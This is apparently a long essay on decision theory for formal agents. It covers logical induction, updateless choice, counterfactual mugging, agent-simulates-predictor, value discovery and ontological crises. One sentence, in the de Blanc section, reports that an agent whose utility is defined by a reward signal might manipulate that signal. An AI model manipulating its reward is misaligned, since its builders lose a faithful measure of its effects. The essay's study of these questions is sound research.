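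E(X) = (1/n) × [P(X > 0) + P(X > 1/n) + … + P(X > (n−1)/n)]

where P is the price of a statement on that day. If the four prices on day 4 are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.5. Nesov's U is a variable of this kind if UX defines a single number in this range. An agent could therefore estimate U without proving its value.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* proposes replacing the utility function with such a variable. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit. Demski finds this a more elegant account of coherence than the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms. In her review of the post, Vanessa Kosoy objects that a full theory would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove results that guide choice. She thinks Demski hasn't shown that logical induction can do this.

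The criterion concerns only the long run. Changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets it, so meeting it doesn't show that today's price for "1,001 is prime" is sensible. The criterion also doesn't guarantee that prices approach the truth for statements that the theory neither proves nor refutes, which is why Demski's agent can put off pressing its button forever. To choose, the agent must also estimate U given each action, and these estimates are unreliable for actions it is nearly sure it won't take.

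Logical induction doesn't settle the agent's attitude to risk either. Suppose an agent can take a sure 45 or a gamble that pays 100 if a remote digit of pi is even and 0 if it is odd, and the market prices "even" at one half. An agent that values money by its square root expects a utility of 5 from the gamble and about 6.7 from the sure 45, so it takes the 45. An agent that values a gamble by its worst possible payment would refuse the same gamble on a coin toss, but it accepts this one. The digit is already fixed, so the worst possible payment is the actual payment, which the agent expects to be 50. To make the agent equally cautious about both gambles, UX would have to refer to the agent's own prices, or the agent would need some rule other than maximising its expectation.

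### Whether a single decision needs expected utility

*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* summarises the usual defence of expected utility in two steps. First, von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates one of their axioms. Second, anyone who violates one of the axioms is disposed to make a series of choices that is certain to leave her worse off than she could have been.

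For example, suppose the agent in the last column of Allais's table starts with the lottery that has better odds. A dealer offers to swap it for the one with the bigger prize for a small fee, and she accepts. The dealer then announces whether the winning ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she wins nothing and has lost the fee. If it is, her lottery now pays 4.5 million on average, but it could still pay nothing, so its utility is about 0.5. For another small fee, she can swap back to her original lottery, which is now certain to pay a million and has a utility of 1. She accepts, so she has paid two fees to end up with the lottery she started with.

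Nesov later doubted that this kind of argument applies to updateless choice. Suppose the agent chooses one policy in advance, covering both announcements, and keeps to it. Swapping once has a utility of −3.5 minus the fee, which is better than the −3.89 from keeping the better odds, and swapping back only adds another fee. She therefore pays once and ignores the dealer's later offer, so the dealer can't exploit her even though she still has Allais's preferences.

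Nesov thinks expected utility comes from requiring an agent's decisions to cohere with one another. An updateless agent makes only one decision, so that decision has no others to cohere with, and there is no reason for the agent's preference to take the form of expected utility. One could ask what the agent would have chosen if some policies had been unavailable, and require coherence among those answers, but the agent never faces those choices. Nesov still thinks any decision theory needs some version of coherence, and he regards updatelessness as incomplete without one.

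Arguments from the long run have a similar limitation. Over 1,000 independent choices, the gamble between 0 and 100 has about a 99.9% chance of paying more in total than a sure 45 each time. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, points out that a good series of choices can include bad ones. Any finite series also still leaves some risk of losing, so one needs a principle for weighing a likely gain against an unlikely loss.

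*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post from April 2026, argues that only expected utility maximisers meet two conditions. First, the agent's choice depends only on the lotteries in front of it. Second, the agent is reflectively stable, which means that when it appoints a successor to face some future choice, it must appoint one that would bring about the same results as it would itself, if one is available. The argument doesn't assume that agents want money or have a utility function.

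The proof's main step constructs two appointments with the same lotteries in the same order, but with the like-minded successor in different positions. An agent that considers only the lotteries must choose the same way in both, so it can't always appoint the like-minded successor. Allais's agent fails the stability condition because she takes the sure million when eleven tickets are left, but beforehand she would appoint someone who tries for the five million. An updateless agent fails the other condition because what it does with eleven tickets left depends on its earlier policy as well as on the lotteries it now faces, so the theorem doesn't answer Nesov.

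### Policies that are better in every state

Complete-class theorems are a more direct answer to Nesov because they can apply to a single choice of policy. Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) explains them for finitely many states and actions. A policy specifies what to do after each observation and has a utility in each state. It is admissible if no other policy is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. The theorem is that every admissible policy maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states.

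Demski's example has two states and three actions. The first action has a utility of 2 in both states, the second has 1 and 10, and the third has 10 and 1. Neither the second nor the third is better than the first in both states, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives an expected utility of 5.5 in each state. The first action is therefore inadmissible, and no assignment of probabilities to the states would make it the best choice.

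In the general proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state. Randomising between policies fills in the space between their points. If a policy is admissible, a flat surface through its point separates the achievable points from those that would be improvements. The slope of that surface gives the probabilities. A commenter found that some of these probabilities may have to be zero, and Demski accepted the correction. For example, always assigning heads a probability of zero can be admissible, but only someone certain of tails would consider it best.

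The theorem gives probabilities for one problem at a time. If utility equals money, preferring the sure million to the mixed lottery requires ticket 1 to have more than four times the combined weight of tickets 2–11. Preferring the bigger prize to the better odds requires it to have less than four times their weight. Each preference is admissible on its own. Objecting that the weights don't match requires comparing the two decisions, which Nesov says an updateless agent has no reason to do.

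The argument also relies on averaging over the coin used to choose between gambles. Suppose one gamble pays 100 on heads, another pays 100 on tails, and a third option pays 45 for sure. Tossing a second coin to choose between the two gambles gives an average of 50 whichever way the first coin lands, so the theorem rules out the sure 45. But the agent could still end up with 0, so an agent that judges options by their worst payment would prefer the sure 45.

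Demski recognises that randomised policies are central to the argument, and suggests including the toss in the description of the state. The random choice then gives 100 in two of the four states and 0 in the other two, so it is no longer better than 45 in every state. Demski also sketches a way to recover expected utility from weaker axioms, though this sometimes allows infinite utilities.

The worst-payment definition is flawed because it violates admissibility. Suppose one bet pays 100 on heads, another pays 45 on heads, and both pay 0 on tails. The worst payment is 0 for both, so the agent is indifferent, although the first bet is never worse and sometimes better. The definition needs a further clause for ties, such as comparing the next-worst payments.

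The commenter who found the zero probabilities also objected that the theorem only rationalises choices after the fact, since an agent might reach an admissible policy by a quite different method and one could then find probabilities that fit it. Demski largely agreed. He also notes that the theorem doesn't require the states to be possibilities the agent is unsure about. If they are people instead, the weights measure how much each person counts, much as in Harsanyi's theorem, so the weights could just as well measure caring as belief.

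In the same discussion, cousin_it describes a version of updateless theory with no probabilities, only a utility function over "combined outcomes" that specify what happens in every possible world. In this version, how bad it is to win nothing can depend on what the other tickets would have paid. Demski's argument assumes it can't, because each policy gets a separate utility in each state. People with Allais's preferences may well reject this assumption, since winning nothing may seem worse to them if they gave up a sure million.

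Easwaran makes such assumptions easier to examine. He starts with probabilities and utilities, adds a restricted version of the rule that an act which does better in every state is preferable, and then adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between acts. If she should prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she should prefer A to C. Some natural indifference conditions let him recover every preference that expected utility requires, while others allow Allais's preferences. Comparing the gamble with the sure 45 state by state doesn't show which is preferable, because the gamble pays more on heads and less on tails. That preference has to come from the indifference conditions, and in Nesov's formalism whoever writes UX has to choose them.

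## When deriving more consequences leads to worse results

Whoever writes UX also has to decide which facts the agent may use to work out the consequences of its actions. Allowing all of them can make results worse, even though extra information usually improves a decision when getting it uses no resources. In a few problems, an agent does badly because it has correctly proved something relevant. These cases differ from the five-and-ten problem, where a spurious result misleads the agent.

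### A coin and a digit of pi

In counterfactual mugging, which Nesov introduced in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. After tails, it asks you for 100. After heads, it pays you 10,000 if you would have handed over the 100 after tails. The coin has landed tails, the predictor has explained all this, and your answer will have no other effects.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth 0. A proof-based agent with "the coin landed tails" among its axioms proves that paying costs 100 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses. If its axioms leave out the result of the toss and define utility as the average over both sides of the coin, it proves that a policy of paying yields 4,950, so it pays.

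The set-up is contrived, but *Embedded Agency* describes a card game with the same structure. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. The rules give Bob a reason to state his real opinion. If Alice shows a low card, she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average of 50 cents per game. If she never shows her card, Bob always says one half and she loses only 25 cents. To get the better average, she has to keep a low card hidden even though showing it would save her money.

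Nesov then replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. The predictor asks for 100 because the digit is even, and says it would have paid 10,000 if the digit had been odd and you were someone who pays when it is even. The digit is 8 in every possible world, whereas the coin could have landed heads. Once an agent has proved that the digit is 8, it can refute the branch in which it would have won. To make the agent pay anyway, whoever writes UX has to include that branch explicitly and give it a weight of one half.

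The predictor also has a problem, because it must work out what you would do in a situation that can't arise. Nesov suggests that it edits your program. Suppose the bet is on the next digit, which is 5, and your program is:

```
if is_odd(pi_digit(10001)):
    pay()
```

If the predictor ran this program unchanged, it would pay. But the predictor replaces the test with "false" to find out what you would do if the digit were even. The edited program doesn't pay, so you don't get the 10,000.

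In the exchange that led to Nesov's post, another participant assumed a predictor that leaves the program alone and simply runs it. An agent that does its own calculation then wins either way. If the digit is even, the agent finds this out and refuses to pay. If the digit is odd, the simulated agent discovers that it is odd and pays, which earns the real agent 10,000. The average results, if even and odd are equally likely beforehand, are as follows:

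| Policy | Predictor edits the program | Predictor runs it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 4,950 | 4,950 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |
| Calculate, and pay only if the digit is odd | 0 | 5,000 |

Using the digit therefore hurts the agent with one predictor and helps it with the other. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concluded that the problem isn't well defined if the agent checks the digit. When the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, unless we suppose its method of checking failed. Someone else asked Nesov what the predictor would do if the bet were on whether 1 is even. He replied that knowledge of a remote digit enters a mind at one place, so its influence is fairly easy to trace, while the fact that 1 is odd affects almost everything. That seems right, but it makes the payoffs depend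 on how the predictor decides to edit the agent.

One argument for paying doesn't require asking what would happen if the digit were different. Suppose an agent can't calculate the millionth digit of pi, but has to write a program that can and that will face the mugging. The agent keeps the winnings and only has to decide whether the program pays when asked. This amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins 10,000 if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. Anyone who would take that bet should write a program that pays, even if the digit will be as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4. A program that refuses therefore goes against its author's reasons for writing it.

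### Agent simulates predictor

In Newcomb's problem, Nesov's agent takes one box because it can't prove what the predictor has done without assuming something about its own choice. Gary Drescher described a version, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent can prove this without such an assumption. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, which can't run the agent's program but can reason about it in general terms. The agent can work out what the predictor will conclude, so it knows what is in the opaque box. It then takes both boxes, because that yields 1,000 more. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets only 1,000. A program that always took one box would have got 1,000,000, since even a weak predictor can tell what it will do.

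*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* proves this for a formal version. The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to some length and fills the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. The agent searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic. It looks first for a proof that some action yields 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0, and takes the action from the first proof it finds.

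1. The predictor's search is finite, so arithmetic can prove how it ends.
2. If the predictor fills the box, arithmetic proves that taking both boxes yields 1,001,000. The agent looks for this first, so it takes both.
3. If the predictor leaves the box empty, arithmetic proves that taking both yields 1,000 and taking one yields 0. The agent again takes both.
4. ZFC can prove that arithmetic proves only truths, which lets it establish the first three steps in a short proof. The predictor finds this proof and leaves the box empty.

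The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor swap theories. The predictor then searches all proofs in arithmetic, and the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to a length limit. The agent can't complete the predictor's search. But because ZFC can prove that arithmetic proves only truths, the agent can prove that the predictor will predict one box if and only if the agent takes one box. It derives a payoff of 1,000,000 for taking one box and 1,000 for taking both, so it takes one. This agent has stronger axioms than the one that fails, but less computing power. The failing agent's extra computing power hurts it by letting it calculate the prediction directly.

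This poses a difficulty for Nesov's account of how an agent recovers its options. In the ordinary problem, the utility function that treats the prediction as fixed fails his test because the agent can't prove any specific values for it. Here the agent can prove them, because it has calculated what is in the opaque box, as if the box were transparent. The function it derives assigns 0 to taking one box and 1,000 to taking both, as a causal decision theorist's would.

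One commenter suggested that the agent may be right to take both boxes, because arithmetic can't prove that ZFC is consistent, so the agent has no proof that the predictor is reliable. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves "one box yields 0" without also proving "one box yields 1,000,000". Giving the agent more trust in the predictor wouldn't obviously help. If the agent could prove what the prediction is and that it is correct, it would know its own action, and could then prove anything about the alternative.

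Another response is that the problem is unfair. Proof-based agents are supposed to do well when the world responds only to what they return, but here two programs that both return "one box" can get different amounts. If one answers immediately and the other only after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow, the predictor fills the box for the first and not for the second. Commenters on LessWrong compared this with a problem that rewards agents for choosing the alphabetically first option, which no agent that maximises utility could reliably win. The agent-simulates-predictor problem seems less arbitrary, because the predictor is only trying to forecast the choice, and people often deal with others who can work out some but not all of what they will do.

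### Which facts to reason from

The proof-based agent does badly in these problems because it reasons from everything it has proved. An updateless agent instead uses only what it knew earlier. Soares and Fallenstein's agent compares policies, each of which assigns an action to every possible observation, and follows the best one whatever it observes. They point out that such an agent can always imitate one that takes its observations into account, but the reverse isn't true.

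In the Counterfactual Blackmail problem, a researcher can release a virus that costs the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is released, paying is $50 million cheaper than refusing, so an agent that reasons from that point pays. The researcher can predict this and releases the virus. An agent that follows a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus.

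This agent should clearly use what it knew before the attack, but there was never a time before the 10,000th digit of pi was even. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, which reports discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that an agent should inherit a "logical prior" from creators who lacked the power to calculate the digit. The agent would refuse to calculate certain things, and so would pay in the mugging, but it would calculate the digit if someone offered it a straightforward bet on it.

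But creators know different amounts of mathematics, and none of these amounts is obviously the right one. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* raises this issue for people who are building an AI together and have to decide how much weight it gives each person's values. If they agree on the weights now, facts they haven't yet worked out may show that the weights were wrong. They could leave the weights to the AI, which will know more. Or they could bargain as though they knew even less than they do, for the same reason an agent might pay in the digit version of the mugging.

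*Embedded Agency* notes that following an earlier self's policy makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A realistic agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along. Its earlier self had no policy for these and couldn't have given them sensible probabilities.

### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that agents face a trade-off between the benefits of using information and of ignoring it. Suppose a quiz host will pay 10,000 for correctly saying whether a certain digit of pi is even. Guessing earns 5,000 on average, and calculating the digit earns 10,000. In the mugging with a predictor that edits programs, an agent that ignores the digit expects 4,950, while one that uses it gets nothing. An agent that knew it would face exactly these two problems could use the digit for the quiz and ignore it in the mugging,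 but Soto thinks agents seldom know so precisely which problems they will face.

Soto argues that other agents could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and decided afterwards what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned. If the decision didn't depend on what it had learned, the agent would just be following a policy chosen in advance.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst result for both. A driver who watches the other and swerves when necessary will never crash, but if the other driver knows this, she has no reason to swerve. Thinking about what the other driver will do can have the same effect as watching her, because it can persuade a driver to swerve. Each driver therefore has a reason to commit to going straight before thinking very much, and if both do this,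 they crash.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it can learn whatever it likes and still respond as its past self would have wanted. Soto accepted that updateless choice is the right way to maximise expected value according to a fixed set of starting probabilities. But he thought that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complicated environments, because they could get stuck with bad initial beliefs and would find it harder to coordinate with agents who started from different beliefs.

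I think both are right, but about different stages of a decision. Once an agent has a good policy, a new proof can't hurt it, because the policy already covers what to do with the proof. In agent simulates predictor, for example, the agent could prove that the box is empty and take one box anyway. But finding a good policy takes reasoning, and at some point the agent has to stop and commit to one. It may commit to a foolish policy if it stops too early, but by reasoning longer it may prove facts it would have done better to ignore. Yudkowsky's reply doesn't help with choosing when to stop.

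### Whether doing better makes a choice rational

The arguments for paying in the mugging assume that a way of choosing is rational if agents who use it do better. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz rejects this assumption in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Suppose a man can keep a ruinous secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer almost always predicts correctly who will pay. Functional decision theory tells the man to refuse, because people who refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz considers this insane, because the man is already facing blackmail and can no longer choose to avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

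He also doubts that people who refuse do better, because this depends on whom one compares. Among people who have received the demand, those who pay do much better. Those who refuse do better only if one counts the demands they never receive. Similarly, in the mugging, among people who are asked for 100, those who refuse end up 100 richer, but among everyone who faces the toss, those who would pay end up 4,950 richer on average.

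Schwarz agrees that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But he thinks the best design would depend on the environment, which might contain someone who punishes users of functional decision theory. The engineer could also change what the agent wants. A causal reasoner with enough pride would rather expose a blackmailer than pay, and one who cared about her twin would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

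In another of his examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows they would make him miserable, but he believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. The theory therefore recommends having children, and he has a worse life than a causal reasoner would. A defender could reply that if the theory recommended against having children, few of its followers' sons would be alive to benefit. As with blackmail, the two sides disagree about whether to count people who never face the choice.

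Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal reasoners also see the value of such policies if they think about them early enough. Before the toss, a causal reasoner who expects the mugging would pay for a way to bind itself to paying. If it could rewrite its own program, it would make itself an agent that pays. But it would not do this to influence a predictor who had already copied its old program, because nothing it does now can affect that copy. This is uncomfortable, since the agent's policy depends on when somebody happened to make the copy. The discomfort doesn't refute Schwarz, who can say that it is sometimes rational to make oneself irrational.

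Nesov's formalism doesn't settle the dispute, because it leaves the definition of UX open. One can define UX to count only what happens after tails or to average over both sides of the coin, and the agent will correctly derive the best action under either definition.

### Being easy to reason about

Soares and Fallenstein describe a game devised by Slepnev. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither receives anything. One player knows her opponent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9. The opponent predicts this, proves that writing 1 earns $1 and writing anything higher earns nothing, and writes 1. She gets $9 of the $10 because her opponent can predict her.

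The opponent could instead rank the consequences of different ways of reasoning, and would find that committing to 9 works well against anyone who adapts. But if both players reason like this, both write 9 and get nothing. When their numbers add up to 10, neither player can gain by changing only their own number, so 5 and 5 is stable, but so is 9 and 1. The players can't choose between these pairs using only statements about what each number yields given the other player's number.

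Nesov suggested early on that in the agent simulates predictor problem, the agent might decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power, so that the predictor has a chance of following its reasoning. Nesov's 2012 post on predictability tries to achieve this with the diagonal rule. The agent spends a limited number of steps looking for a proof that the predictor expects it to take one box, and takes both boxes if it finds one. If the predictor correctly predicts one box, then no proof of that prediction can be found within the limit, so the agent may still be able to treat the prediction as depending on its choice. A commenter wondered whether the predictor would simply predict that the agent takes both boxes.

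More recently, Nesov has described the problem as a sign that "greedy consequentialism doesn't quite work". He would have an agent choose a policy that others can easily learn and understand. He regards this as a coordination problem, because an agent can't decide on its own what its actions will mean to others. He also criticises most updateless theories for having agents try to commit first when they should let others take their turns. A related proposal on LessWrong is for agents to identify what they all know about one another and let a shared procedure choose on that basis. In the number game, such a procedure would presumably choose 5 and 5, since the players' shared knowledge of the rules gives neither a better claim. In agent simulates predictor, it would use only reasoning that the predictor could also follow, and could recommend taking one box.

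This concedes a lot, because in 2010 Nesov's agent needed only definitions of its action and its utility. If it also has to be easy for other agents to understand, what it should do depends partly on what they can prove, which may be much less than it can prove itself. Nesov only vaguely expects that a theory built on coordination will work out. An agent that ranks proved results has no reason to keep its reasoning simple enough for a weaker predictor to follow. Its consequence statements describe what happens if it takes one box or both, but not what happens if it reaches that choice in a simpler way.

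## Unknown implications of values and changes of concepts

An agent may need proofs to find out what it values as well as what will happen, because it can accept a definition without knowing what it implies. For example, the definition of a prime number determines whether 1,001 is prime, even if someone who understands the definition hasn't yet looked for factors. Similarly, UX can determine how good an outcome is before the agent has worked it out.

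On this view, moral discovery is largely deduction. Suppose a woman wants less suffering, wherever it occurs, and has always used flypaper. If she becomes convinced that flies suffer, Nesov's account suggests that her values are the same and she has learned what they imply, though she may say that they have changed. She could know every fact about a fly's nervous system and still be unsure whether it meets her definition of suffering. Demski wanted to allow for this kind of doubt, which on this account doesn't require any moral facts beyond the physical ones.

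Some of these questions may have no answer. If UX is strong enough to express arithmetic, there are statements it neither proves nor refutes, and the value of an action could depend on one of them. Nesov expected that no general method could extract all the answers from such a definition in advance, so the agent would have to work on the questions as decisions came up.

### Acting before the calculation is finished

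An agent can sometimes choose without knowing how good either option is. Let d be the digit of pi in decimal place 10^100, and suppose UX implies the following:

| Action | Utility |
|---|---|
| 1 | d + 3 |
| 2 | d + 5 |
| 3 | 2d |

If only the first two actions are available, the agent can prove that action 2 yields 2 more than action 1, although it can't calculate either utility. Nesov's October 2010 post, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, lets a consequence statement give the outcome as a formula, so "A = 2 ⇒ U = d + 5" is acceptable if "d + 5" is on the agent's list. The agent then has to prove which formula stands for the larger number.

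This flexibility is risky because it again allows the argument in Newcomb's problem that taking both boxes yields 1,000 more than b, the amount in the opaque box. Nesov's requirement of specific values excluded this argument.

The agent should therefore ignore a shared term only if its choice doesn't affect that term. To check, it can first look for the term's value under each choice. In Newcomb's problem it finds that b is 1,000,000 if it takes one box and 0 if it takes both, so b doesn't cancel out. It finds nothing like this for d. But a failed search doesn't prove independence, since a long calculation could contain a disguised copy of the agent. If the agent stops searching and ignores d, it is assuming independence without having proved it.

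Action 3 is better than action 2 only if d is 6 or more. An agent that considers all ten digits equally likely expects 9 from action 3 and 9.5 from action 2, so it takes action 2. If it calculated d before choosing, it would expect 10.5. The calculation is worth doing if it reduces this value by less than 1.

Moral reflection seems to be worthwhile in much the same circumstances. The woman with the flypaper can choose between two charities for the blind without deciding whether flies suffer, because the answer affects both options equally. But the answer could change her decision about whether to spray her kitchen.

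### Whether experience teaches an agent what it values

In the discussion of *Controlling Constant Programs*, Nesov makes the stronger claim that a formal agent's preference never changes, so the agent can learn more about it from observation only by resolving logical uncertainty. Since the agent's choice is updateless, observations determine only which part of its plan applies and which parts are worth working out first.

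The exception for logical uncertainty is broader than it may seem. Someone who reads 391 on a calculator learns by observation what 17 × 23 is. Many ordinary experiences could work like this. Suppose a man expects to hate living alone, tries it, and is happy. If he values his own contentment, he has learned how a person like him responds to solitude, and his values haven't changed.

Parenthood is harder to classify. A man with no interest in children has a daughter and would now give up his career for her. He might say he had always valued whatever he would come to love, and has now discovered that this includes her. But he could say the same if he had joined a cult. If a definition of value can include "whatever I come to want", any change in what a person wants can count as a discovery, and no experience could be evidence against Nesov's claim.

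A better test is whether the earlier person would accept the later judgment if she could see how it came about. Suppose a woman who despises gambling learns that after a year in casinos she would care about little else. She would probably avoid casinos rather than conclude that gambling had been valuable all along. The year would replace her values with new ones.

This doesn't refute Nesov, whose claim is about agents that keep the same definition. He explicitly excludes people, who don't know what they want. But then the claim is true of formal agents by construction, and it gives us no way to tell discovery from change in a person, who has no written definition to check.

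### Valuing things outside space and time

Nesov's agent in Newcomb's problem values the number that world() returns. Its proofs would be the same if there were no boxes or money, or if nobody ever ran the program. So it can already value something with no location. Its utility could also be the number of programs on some fixed list that return the same output as the agent. If seven of them return 1 and three return 2, the agent does better by returning 1.

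Nesov accepts this consequence. He thinks a person can care about a mathematical structure that doesn't contain her, and even suggests that people care very slightly about what happens in Tolkien's Middle-earth.

The critic would not say that he controls whether his number of open eyes is odd, but he would have said so if a light came on whenever the number was odd. Someone replied that a light being on is also fairly abstract compared with the underlying physics. That is a reasonable answer about control, but the critic also asked why he should care about a function like the parity of his open eyes when infinitely many others also depend on him. The formalism provides no answer to this question because it takes the definition of value as given.

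People who seem to value abstractions often value something more concrete. A mathematician may hope that a conjecture is true, but she can't make it true. She can look for a proof, and finding one would be an event in the world. It is hard to think of anyone who would give up an afternoon to increase the number of programs that agree with them. The formalism can represent such a preference, but that isn't evidence that anyone has it.

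Another worry in the discussion was that preferences about infinite abstractions would add all the problems in the philosophy of mathematics to those of ethics. Nesov had hoped to avoid this by limiting preference to programs, but found that he needed the more general version. The critic replied that human decision-making evolved in a single, definite world, so there may be no unique way to extend it to all mathematical structures. Nesov answered that the aim is to find out what people's goals already are, not to extend them. But if those goals don't cover these structures, there may be no preferences about them to find.

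### When concepts change

A person can also state her values in terms that later turn out not to fit the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep part of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects, it may be unable to tell which states it prefers. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the model an agent uses to describe and predict its environment.

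Nesov's agent can avoid such a crisis because its values can be about a universe it doesn't live in. If UX describes a universe that obeys Newton's laws, that universe is a valid mathematical object, and no experiment can show that the agent was wrong to value it. The agent could keep choosing whatever is best for that universe after learning that it lives in a different one. This is worrying because most people want their values to apply to the actual world, whatever it turns out to be like. For the agent's values to do so, UX would have to specify the actual world indirectly, perhaps as whatever produces the agent's observations, and the agent would still need to find the things it values there.

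Although an agent's possible perceptions stay the same when its theory changes, De Blanc rejects defining utility entirely by them because the agent's builders usually care about its effects on the world. A reward signal only stands in for those effects, and the agent might manipulate it.

De Blanc's own method translates the old utility function into the new model. Each model has finitely many hidden states, and each action leads to a next state and an observation with certain probabilities. The method looks for two maps, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones. Both maps can be probabilistic, so a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3. The utility of a new state is the average utility of its corresponding old states under φ, weighted by these probabilities.

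To choose the maps, de Blanc compares two ways of predicting what an action will do. The agent can use the new model directly, or it can translate its state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate the result back. If T₀ and T₁ are the tables of probabilities for an action in the old and new models, the aim is for

φ⁻¹ T₀ φ ≈ T₁

De Blanc makes the same comparison in the other direction and also checks that the models predict similar observations. A program starts with random maps and makes repeated small changes that reduce the total disagreement.

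The test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best maps from ten runs of the program give this translation:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Utility |
|---|---|---|
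| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

As expected, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the two ends, but the middle of the five places is translated back to itself only about 28% of the time.

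The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see the thing it values. De Blanc's maps depend only on the structure of the models, so they can't preserve differences in value that don't affect predictions. If two old states have the same role in the old model, swapping them gives an equally good translation, even if one is wonderful and the other terrible. The method therefore wouldn't help someone who thought that two creatures could behave identically while only one of them suffered.

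De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models or agents whose sensors change. He suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their understanding of the world changes.

### Values about everyday things

People kept wanting warm rooms as theories of heat changed, without having to translate that desire into the terms of each new theory. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* offers an explanation. If quarks are no more basic than tables in an agent's beliefs, her values can be about tables directly, and "the room is warm" can have its own desirability. When she learns quantum physics, she adds new propositions and works out how they bear on whether the room is warm. She still needs to connect the two descriptions, but the connection is a matter of belief that she can check with a thermometer.

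In de Blanc's corridor, "I am at the right end" means the same with four places or five, so the agent doesn't need to translate it. A desire to be in the third place from the left is less clear, since that place is next to the right end when there are four places but in the middle when there are five.

Sometimes a new theory splits a concept the agent values into several. Suppose two lovers, one of them on a fast spaceship, promise to think of each other at the same moment every day. According to relativity, whether two distant events happen at the same moment depends on who is measuring. "We think of each other at the same moment" now has at least two meanings, one for each lover's measurements. Jeffrey's averaging formula doesn't determine how much either lover should care about each meaning.

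In her review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that the problem of changing concepts is real, but thinks Jeffrey's framework offers "only some hint of a solution at best", because it still lacks a language and an update rule. The lovers' case supports her, since saying that their values were about moments all along doesn't help them keep the promise.

### Valuing computations

Kosoy also thinks an agent can keep its utility function if the function applies to the right things. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose that value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out, not to physical states. The relevant computation for a selfish agent is its own program running on particular experiences, and for an agent that wants diamonds, it is a simulation of the physics that defines diamonds.

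Kosoy and Appel considered giving every physical theory a map to the concepts in which the agent states its values, much like de Blanc's φ. They rejected this because such a map makes some absurd theories look simple. For example, a theory in which a constant of physics doubles if all the paperclips are red would need an enormous description in terms of particles. If the theory already includes a map that identifies paperclips, the condition adds only a few words, so an agent that favours simple theories would take the possibility too seriously.

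Their theory therefore needs a way to tell, without using the agent's concepts, which computations a universe runs. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a post from April 2025, explains the idea using 7 × 9. The test takes all the conceivable answers to every calculation, including wrong ones, and checks which are compatible with the physical history of the universe. The universe has computed 7 × 9 if its history is compatible only with 63, but not if the history could have been the same whatever the answer was. In the second case, nobody has worked out the product in their head or on a calculator, and nobody has arranged 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

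An agent that already knew every mathematical truth couldn't use this test, because it would consider 63 the only possible value of 7 × 9 and would conclude that every universe computes 7 × 9. The theory therefore depends on uncertainty about logical consequences. It is called "infra-Bayesian" because it represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each policy by its worst expected result within the set.

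Utility then depends on what the answers are and which of them the universe computes. These are the same kinds of facts under any physics, so the agent can replace its physical theory without changing its utility function. Under this theory, unlike Nesov's, it also matters to the agent whether a computation actually runs.

The original version had a serious drawback, the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy illustrates it with an agent that can experience only a red room or a green room. The agent may prefer either room, but it must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best. The principle also implies that the destruction of the universe is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can never be bad, even if that world is full of misery.

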